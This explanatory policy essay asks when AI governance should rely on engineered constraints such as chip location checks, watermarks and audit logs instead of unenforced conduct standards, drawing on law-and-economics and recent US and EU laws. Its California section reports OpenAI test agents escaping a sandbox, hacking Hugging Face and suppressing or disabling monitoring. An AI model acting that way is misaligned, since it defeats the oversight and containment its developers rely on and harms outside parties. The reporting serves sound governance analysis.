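# When AI Governance Should Use Engineered Constraints Instead of Unenforceable Ethical Standards

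## What is an engineered constraint, and what would it replace?

An engineered constraint is a technical feature that prevents, reveals or records an unwanted act involving artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include location checks on AI chips, hidden marks in AI-generated pictures, and automatic logs of what an AI system did. Governments can require such features, or they can state how developers, sellers and users ought to behave and rely on good faith or enforcement for compliance.

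The trade in AI chips shows both approaches applied to the same problem. AI chips are processors designed for the heavy arithmetic that AI systems need, and the US company Nvidia designs the best known ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, enforces the restriction. But much of what an exporter knows about where its chips end up comes from the buyer. The buyer declares in writing that it is the end user, which is in effect a pledge not to let the chips reach a banned buyer.

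In March 2026, US prosecutors described how little such a pledge can guarantee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors and later for a Commerce Department inspection, and cameras recorded two of the conspirators using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that one of the three accused, the broker Ting-Wei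 Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Another, Wally Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer, Super Micro, denies the charges.

The alternative is a chip whose location officials can check remotely. In ping-based location verification, trusted servers at known locations exchange signals with the chip and time the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, whatever address the paperwork gives. A dummy server labelled with a genuine serial number would fail this check because it cannot answer the ping. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the method would flag chips outside their intended locations, give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling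 it would deter. Officials would still have to pursue any missing chips, which would keep working in the meantime.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using many examples, until the outputs improve. Running the trained model is called inference. Both training and inference take computing power, or compute. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. A single request to a trained model takes far less compute, though popular models handle enormous numbers of requests. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying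 two numbers.

Who holds a model's weights matters a great deal for regulation. A developer that keeps them on its own machines and offers the model through a website can filter requests, log them, or cut a customer off. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A person with the file can remove a filter or turn off logging, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

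### From principle to technical mandate

A principle states a value to pursue, for example that AI should respect privacy or that advanced technology should not strengthen hostile armies. *Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024), a review of 174 papers, describes principles as norms that people should fulfil as far as circumstances allow, and contrasts this with treating a goal as a checklist of requirements.

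A conduct standard sets out how people or firms should behave. One example is that exporters should take care that their customers do not resell chips to banned buyers. A standard works only if the people or firms it covers choose to comply or someone enforces it. Often, AI companies have not kept their voluntary pledges and no one has enforced them.

A rule is a conduct standard precise enough for an outsider to judge whether someone has complied. For example, no chip above a stated performance may go to China without a licence. Precision makes a breach easier to prove, but it doesn't physically prevent one. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly crossed the border despite such a rule.

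A technical mandate is a legal duty to build in an engineered constraint. The obvious candidate in the chip trade is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers hardware, firmware and software but also periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would decide which option to require. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists company attestations, which are signed statements of the kind that failed in the alleged smuggling scheme. Depending on what the department chose, the Act might produce an engineered constraint or only more paperwork. In mid-November 2026 it was still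 one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill.

A regulator still has to make manufacturers obey a mandate, but the mandate can replace reliance on each later buyer's word and some of the work of policing those buyers one by one.

### Law, norms, markets and architecture

In the late 1990s the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets, and architecture, meaning the built physical or digital environment. On a residential street, a speeding driver faces a fine under the law, disapproval from neighbours (a norm), and the cost of insurance (a market pressure). A speed bump is architecture, and it works without a police officer present. Law can also work through architecture, as when it requires a council to install the bump, and a technical mandate is an example of this.

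Scholars now call this field regulation by design. Prifti and colleagues classify its methods by how much flexibility they allow. Hardcoding builds in a fixed requirement that applies regardless of context. Encryption is one example, and a speed bump is another, since it slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Softcoding responds to context and steers people while leaving them a choice, as a roadside display does when it rewards slow drivers with a smiling face. Regulators can also use assessment criteria, such as a risk assessment, to evaluate a design without dictating it.

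The review then distinguishes three practices by whom the design acts on and to what end:

- *Compliance by design* makes users obey. The review's example is a platform that blocks illegal uploads.
- *Optimisation by design* makes the technology itself meet a standard, as when engineers anonymise the data a system handles.
- *Value creation by design* gives users more of something worth having, such as clear information about their privacy choices.

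A chip that will not run for an unlicensed owner would be compliance by design. A hidden mark in every AI-generated picture looks more like optimisation, and a visible label explaining how a picture was made is closest to value creation. These distinctions are useful because, according to the review, the standard complaints about rigidity, lost autonomy and damage to the rule of law concern compliance by design and need not apply to the other categories. However, privacy was the goal in 89 of the 174 papers. The categories come largely from consent forms and data protection, so they fit export controls less neatly.

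### From prevention to recording

For policy, the more practical way to distinguish engineered constraints is by their strength, which ranges from making an act impossible to only recording it.

| What the constraint does | Example in AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an act impossible | A chip that stops working outside approved countries | Keep owners from disabling the mechanism |
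| Makes it conditional on permission | A chip that needs a renewed digital licence to keep running | Decide who gets permission |
| Makes it visible | Location verification; watermarks and provenance metadata | Notice the signal and respond |
| Records it | An audit log | Obtain the log, read it and respond |

"Impossible" here means impossible without breaking the mechanism, which a determined owner with physical possession of a chip may well try to do. The Chip Security Act has a weaker aim, which is to make diversion visible. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

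Ordinary export controls are harder to classify. The law makes an export conditional on a licence, but nothing inside the chip checks for one. Any physical constraint the controls impose comes from a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that nearly everyone must pass through and few firms control.

Watermarks and provenance metadata are visibility tools. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that software can detect. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about how it was made. The main standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Neither tool stops anyone from making or sharing a fake. Anyone with the right software can look for a watermark, because it travels with the content. An audit log, a time-ordered record of what a system did, is weaker in this respect because the company whose conduct is in doubt usually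 holds it until an outsider has both the right and a reason to ask for it.

Training-compute thresholds do not fit on the scale because they only determine which models or developers have legal duties. A threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in FLOP, above which those duties apply, much like the weight above which a lorry driver needs a different class of licence. Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because they can count operations more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. The duties may be conduct standards, such as testing a model with due care, or technical mandates, such as keeping logs. How much a threshold achieves depends on those duties as well as on where lawmakers set the number.

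### A mixed law: the EU ban on "nudification" apps

Few laws are purely one or the other. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, to ban nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material about an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A firm that supplies an AI system breaches the ban if the system is intended to produce such material or lacks safeguards against producing it.

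The intended-use part of the ban is a rule about conduct, which forbids firms from marketing a system whose purpose is to generate the banned material. An app that makes intimate images with the subject's consent can stay lawful, but the regulation's preamble calls for reliable ways to obtain and prove that consent, which amounts to a permission gate.

The safeguards limb covers general image generators whose makers never meant them for this use. A supplier breaches it if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the supplier has failed to provide reasonable and adequate safeguards. This is close to a technical mandate, but it prescribes a result and lets the supplier choose the method. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse such requests, and filtering both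 prompts and outputs. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The engineered constraint is therefore part of a conduct standard, because somebody must still judge what is "reasonable". For deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system professionally, the ban regulates only conduct and applies only to use for the purpose of making the banned material.

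Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU. That was one day after the ban took effect, far too soon to judge enforcement. But the figure is what one would expect from the intended-use limb, since a prohibition does not itself take a website offline, and an operator whose whole business is the banned purpose has little reason to install a filter. The safeguards limb probably has more influence on large companies that want to keep selling in Europe.

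The AI Act's labelling provisions combine a technical mandate with voluntary guidance. Suppliers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable format, but the marks need to be robust and reliable only as far as is "technically feasible". For practical steps, firms can consult a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced in June.

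*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks of the chip bill, "Can embedded technical controls substitute for institutional enforcement?" The same question applies to compute thresholds, watermarks and logs. When should a government replace a conduct standard with an engineered constraint? Any answer must account for gaming, in which people defeat a technical rule's purpose by meeting its letter or moving outside its scope, and ossification, in which the rule stays in force after the technology it was written for has changed.

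## Why do ethical standards for AI go unenforced?

Whether a government should replace a conduct standard depends on why the standard is failing. There are four common causes, and more than one can apply at once:

1. The standard is too vague to breach. A promise to advance privacy, for example, fits almost anything a company does. The remedy is tighter drafting.
2. Nobody can see the breach. A chip may be in the wrong country, or a developer's security may be poor, without any outsider knowing. The remedy is some way of finding out.
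3. Nobody has the power to act. A researcher may document a broken promise that no official can make the company keep. The remedy is a law that gives an agency or prosecutor that power.
4. The penalty is smaller than the gain, so a company can treat it as a business expense. The remedy is a bigger penalty.

An engineered constraint is clearly needed only when a breach is hidden, and even then an inspector or a whistleblower is sometimes enough. The alleged smuggling of Super Micro servers is a fairly pure example of a hidden breach. The export rule was precise, BIS had the power to enforce it, and the accused faced criminal charges. But officials had no reliable way to know where the servers were, and the alleged replica servers were meant to fool human inspectors.

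Engineering helps less with the other causes. Engineers cannot build a feature for a goal that nobody has defined. A technical mandate also needs its own enforcer. A feature that blocks an act can make up for a weak penalty, but raising the penalty is often simpler.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor them.

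In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point on an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

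The published abstract gives an average score of 52%, though other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving a federal testing institute access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

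The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may keep quiet about how it protects its weights because a description would help a thief. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The researchers may also have missed documents, since companies often bury or withdraw them. A point does not prove compliance either, because the evidence came from the company. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed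 anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

The 17% is therefore better evidence that breaches or compliance were hidden than that bad faith was widespread. By the end of 2024, outsiders could not tell whether most of the signatories were guarding their weights at all. An engineered constraint, such as a tamper-resistant record of who copied the weights, might help, but an inspector sworn to secrecy could also find out a good deal.

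The commitments were also vague, because they did not define how much action was enough. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgments before discussing the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording. Meta earned the point for "protecting children" by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws, but the researchers withheld the point because the company had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

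The study recommends precise wording, commitments that fit each company's role in the industry, and regular disclosure that the public can check. None of these is a technical mandate.

### Turning promises into duties

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed another set of voluntary commitments. The commitments centered on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess its most capable models and what it will do about any dangers it finds. California, New York and Illinois have since written similar frameworks into law.

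California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even when a developer has broken only its own rules. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow. For those practices, the main change is that the Attorney General can now sue a company for abandoning them.

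In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), OpenAI's framework commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. OpenAI published no tiers for the three major releases that followed. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to a different internal framework it had used to assess the models. The Midas Project replied that this framework does not assess loss of control.

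Whoever is right, a small non-profit could make the accusation just by comparing public documents. It needed no technical feature because the alleged breach was a failure to publish. Such documents are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's models were under control.

SB 53 also lets each company decide what to promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A developer that writes a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a loose framework, so over time the law could encourage vaguer frameworks.

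Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. An earlier text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the final law omits that requirement. The $1 million maximum is also very small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and far below the 7% of worldwide turnover that the EU can demand under its nudification ban.

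In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is probably because the agents injured nobody, although they accessed some customers' data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted a stronger one. Widening the legal definition of a reportable incident would remedy this kind of gap.

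New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has also gone further in giving officials the means to act. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General was creating a dedicated enforcement unit.

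Illinois has done the most to address hidden breaches. A law signed in July 2026 requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, a requirement no other US jurisdiction has, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Auditors can look beyond a company's published claims, but they depend on the records and access they get. The future of all three laws is uncertain because the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

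### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. California is trying to enforce duties of conduct after the fact, under laws that do not prescribe how a company must build or contain an AI system.

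The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

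The case illustrates how much an enforcer can do without engineered constraints. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. A legal power to demand answers can therefore expose some hidden breaches.

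But a subpoena can only expose what the company knows. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate complaint that four advocacy groups brought in November against OpenAI and four other developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days after it happened. If so, a subpoena served that week would have found nothing. Better monitoring inside the company might have detected the attack, which is an argument for an engineered constraint. But monitoring software can fail too. California's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The test environment from which the agents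 escaped was also an engineered constraint, which OpenAI had built for its own use.

The financial penalty California seeks looks small, at $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which probably matters more. Such an order could even require specific technical safeguards, and a general duty of conduct would then have led to an engineered constraint for one company.

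### The case for soft law

Some analysts think governments should be slow to replace voluntary standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "soft law", meaning guidelines, industry standards and other norms that no court enforces directly. In this view, legislators cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few months, but companies and standards bodies can revise a voluntary code quickly, and existing consumer-protection and liability law still applies when someone is harmed.

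Wang and colleagues criticise the White House commitments but acknowledge that voluntary measures have similar advantages. Such measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal, aim at something other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, supporting mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

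California's suit gives the soft-law case some support, since the state found usable claims in general law that predates modern AI. But the state applied that law only after the agents had broken into another company's systems, and a lawsuit cannot undo irreversible harm. Flexibility is most useful where nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, and it is a poor reason to be vague about matters engineers already understand, such as who may copy a model's weights.

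Companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence against the view that firms never give up an advantage voluntarily, because six weeks is a long time in a race between AI developers.

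The effect on risk may still be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its announcement does not bind its rivals. The estimate excludes the value of the security work, which could be worth more than the lost days. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders largely have to take its word that training has stopped.

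### Human control as a norm between states

Enforcement is even harder between governments, because no court has authority over them. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.

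All four causes of failure are present here. The two countries have no agreed text defining whether a person who approves a target in two seconds is in control. Neither can easily check how the other's weapons work, no neutral body can rule on a breach, and there is no agreed penalty. A shared statement may still be useful as a basis for later talks or as guidance for each country's officers.

An engineered constraint would be hard to design even if both governments wanted one. A weapon could require a human to press a button before it fires, and an inspector could confirm that the button works, but a software update could remove the requirement the next day without changing anything the inspector had looked at. AI chips are easier to verify because they are physical objects and their supply chain has chokepoints.

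## What makes a built-in limit work better than a rule?

A built-in limit is worth its cost when it changes what people do more cheaply than a rule and a penalty could. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968, gives the standard account of what a penalty can do. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better by it than by spending the same time and money on something else. For a firm that neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to a simple inequality. The firm breaks a rule when:

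G > p × F

G is the firm's gain from the breach, p is the chance that officials catch and convict it, and F is the penalty.

A government can therefore deter the firm by raising either p or F. Raising p is expensive because it takes more investigators, lawyers and judges. Becker noted that wages made up 85 to 90% of US police costs in the 1960s. A larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so if offenders are risk-neutral, the optimal policy in the model is to catch very few of them and punish those very heavily.

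In practice, penalties can only be so large. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion, and many offenders cannot pay. In his overview *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the legal economist Steven Shavell explains that if an injurer pays for only one harm in ten, damages should be ten times the harm. But firms often cause harm that exceeds everything they own, and a fine larger than a firm's assets adds no deterrence. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

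An engineered constraint changes the inequality in two ways. It adds a cost, c, of defeating the mechanism, and it can raise the chance of detection from p to a higher value, p′. The firm now breaks the rule only when:

G > c + p′ × F

A chip that stops working outside approved countries deters smuggling mainly by raising its cost, since a smuggler must pay engineers to get the chip working again. An audit log works mainly by raising the chance that violators are caught. Becker's model already allowed for this second effect, because it treated fingerprinting and wiretapping as technologies that make convictions cheaper.

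### A worked example

Suppose a firm could gain $10 million by diverting a batch of AI chips to a banned buyer. The penalty is $40 million, including any profit a court would confiscate, and the firm owns $50 million in total. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Cost of getting round the mechanism | Chance of conviction | Expected penalty | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | None | 10% | $4 million | $6 million |
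| Rule plus location check | $3 million | 20% | $8 million | –$1 million |
| Location check, cheap fake signal | $0.2 million | 10% | $4 million | $5.8 million |
| Location check, rented chips | $2 million | 0% | None | $8 million |

With the rule alone, smuggling is profitable. A bigger fine would not help much, because deterring the firm at a 10% chance of conviction would take a penalty above $100 million, and the firm has only $50 million. Inspectors could also deter the firm by raising the chance of conviction above 25%, so the location check has to cost less than the extra inspections to be the better choice. In the second row, the check deters the firm because smuggling would lose it $1 million on average.

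In the third row, someone has started selling a $200,000 device that sends fake location signals. Developing the first one may have cost millions, but later buyers pay only for a copy. The location check still costs money to run, but smuggling is almost as profitable as before.

In the fourth row, a data centre in a permitted country has begun renting out the same chips, so the banned buyer can do its work there without anyone attacking the check. The firm arranges this for $2 million and, if the law does not cover rental, commits no offence. Officials would see every chip where it should be, and the mechanism would have prevented smuggling but none of the harm that the export rule was meant to prevent.

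### Costs that a rule does not have

The table covers only the firm's gains and losses. Becker judged a law by its total cost to society, which includes the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. An engineered constraint can reduce all of these and still raise the total, because it has costs of its own.

One drawback is that the mechanism can block or disrupt lawful use. Suppose that 1,000 buyers own chips with a location check, that 20 of them divert their chips, and that the check flags 90% of the diverters and, by mistake, 2% of the honest buyers. Officials would receive 18 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so more than half of the firms under suspicion would be innocent, even though the check is right about 98% of the time. The false alerts would be a nuisance if they only led to phone calls, but if they switched off the chips, about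 20 honest data centres would lose their business for a while.

AI chips could realistically trigger false alerts. According to CSIS, the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and some data centres deliberately have no internet connection. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, but it may also be switched off or offline in the data centre where it belongs.

The mechanism also costs money to run, though sometimes less than its opponents imply. CSIS puts the firmware update for rapid location checks at under $1 million, and a global network of 100 to 500 trusted servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. Staff to handle audits, incidents and export paperwork would add to the cost, as would any lost sales to customers who distrust a chip that reports its location.

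Automation could lower some of these costs. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. They propose software that would continuously inspect a system for breaches and repair them, since a human assessment can be out of date as soon as it is finished. They present a design and do not test a working product. They also note that software lacking a relevant fact may pass a system that breaks the law, and that outdated information can cause it to wrongly pass or fail a system. Checking facts from an untrusted supplier is still an open research problem when the inspector cannot examine the data directly.

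The third drawback comes from the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. Some proxies are reliable. A regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, because the operator cannot change the chemistry that links the two. A chip's location is a much weaker proxy for who benefits from its use. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could serve a US university or a Chinese military contractor. A proxy can also become less reliable after a government adopts it, because people who want to avoid the rule will look for ways to cause the same harm with a lower reading.

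### When should somebody decide what the law requires?

A law can require drivers to stay below 100 kilometres an hour or to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first a rule and the second a standard. (A conduct standard, as defined earlier, can be either.) With a rule, lawmakers decide which speeds are acceptable before anyone drives, whereas with a standard, a court decides afterwards.

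Lawmakers must do a lot of research to set a good speed limit, but drivers and courts can then apply that rule easily. A standard such as "reasonable speed" is quick to write, but every driver must guess what it means and every court must work it out again. A rule is therefore better when the same situation arises often, while a standard suits situations that are rare or vary a great deal. Drivers are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

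An engineered constraint is even more rigid than a rule, because its content must be settled before the product ships and no judge can make an exception for a user. Such a constraint can be worthwhile for chip exports or for labelling AI-generated pictures, where similar acts occur in huge numbers, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether one unusual new model is safe to release. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter on how specific the law should be, observes that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any time. Regulators who wrote a detailed rule for those systems might apply it only a few times before the systems changed.

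Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, since both rules and standards can be simple or full of exceptions. Engineers could therefore build a location check that allows for repairs, resales and chips in transit. Those exceptions would reduce the number of honest owners it flags, but each one would take work to define and would give smugglers another false explanation to use.

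### Before or after the harm

Lawmakers can also choose when to intervene. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes preventing an act, punishing the act, and punishing the harm that results. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes an act, whether or not there is a fire. A lawsuit after a car crash punishes harm. A chip that shuts down abroad prevents an act, as the fence does, while a location check helps officials punish diversion, ideally before the chips have done any damage.

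Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should determine whether to make firms pay for harm afterwards or regulate them beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Officials often know less about a risk than the people creating it, which is a reason to impose liability after harm occurs rather than set limits in advance. If officials do not know how dangerous an exposed live wire is, they can let its owner judge the risk and pay for any injuries. AI developers usually know far more about their own models than officials do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system in the real world. It argues for more attention to the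 law's response after harm occurs, including reforms that would shift part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers. In export control, the government may be better informed than the seller because it may have intelligence about a buyer that the seller lacks.

The law has more reason to act before harm occurs when the people responsible could not pay for it. Shavell gives the example of an act that benefits a person by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only the harm, the threat deters only people with at least 500 in assets, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels out the benefit. If the law punishes the act every time, assets of 50 are enough. A shell company set up to buy AI chips may own almost nothing, so the threat of damages would hardly affect it.

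The low chance of a lawsuit is another reason a built-in limit can work better than a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy it and use it. People will not sue until they know they have been harmed, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites legal scholars who compare AI harms to privacy and public-health harms, which may stay latent for a long time.

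Either approach can cost less to run. Courts deal only with the small share of risky acts that end in harm, but legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Prevention can be cheap, as with the fence, or absurdly expensive, as in Shavell's example of putting a police officer in every car to stop the driver from speeding. A built-in mechanism may do part of that officer's job at a tiny fraction of the cost.

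Governments can combine approaches. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyses a regulator that cannot see how much harm each firm might do and so must set the same standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous ones. If firms must also pay for harm, those that pose larger risks have a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower. This benefit disappears if liability does not affect firms because they are too poor to pay or too unlikely to be sued.

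For AI, the model supports a modest technical mandate alongside liability. A law that protected developers from lawsuits once they installed the required feature would lose much of the benefit, because the firms with the most dangerous systems would have little reason to do more.

### Regulating means, results or management

Even a government that has decided to act early must choose what to regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide the options by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes:

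- Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney.
- Performance-based regulation prescribes the result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.
- Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, follow the plan.

Prescribing the means works best when firms have similar operations and their technology is stable. Otherwise the required device will be wasteful for some firms and inadequate for others, and nobody will have much reason to invent a better one. Prescribing results works only if regulators can inexpensively measure those results, or at least a good proxy for them. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for regulating management when firms differ and results are hard to measure.

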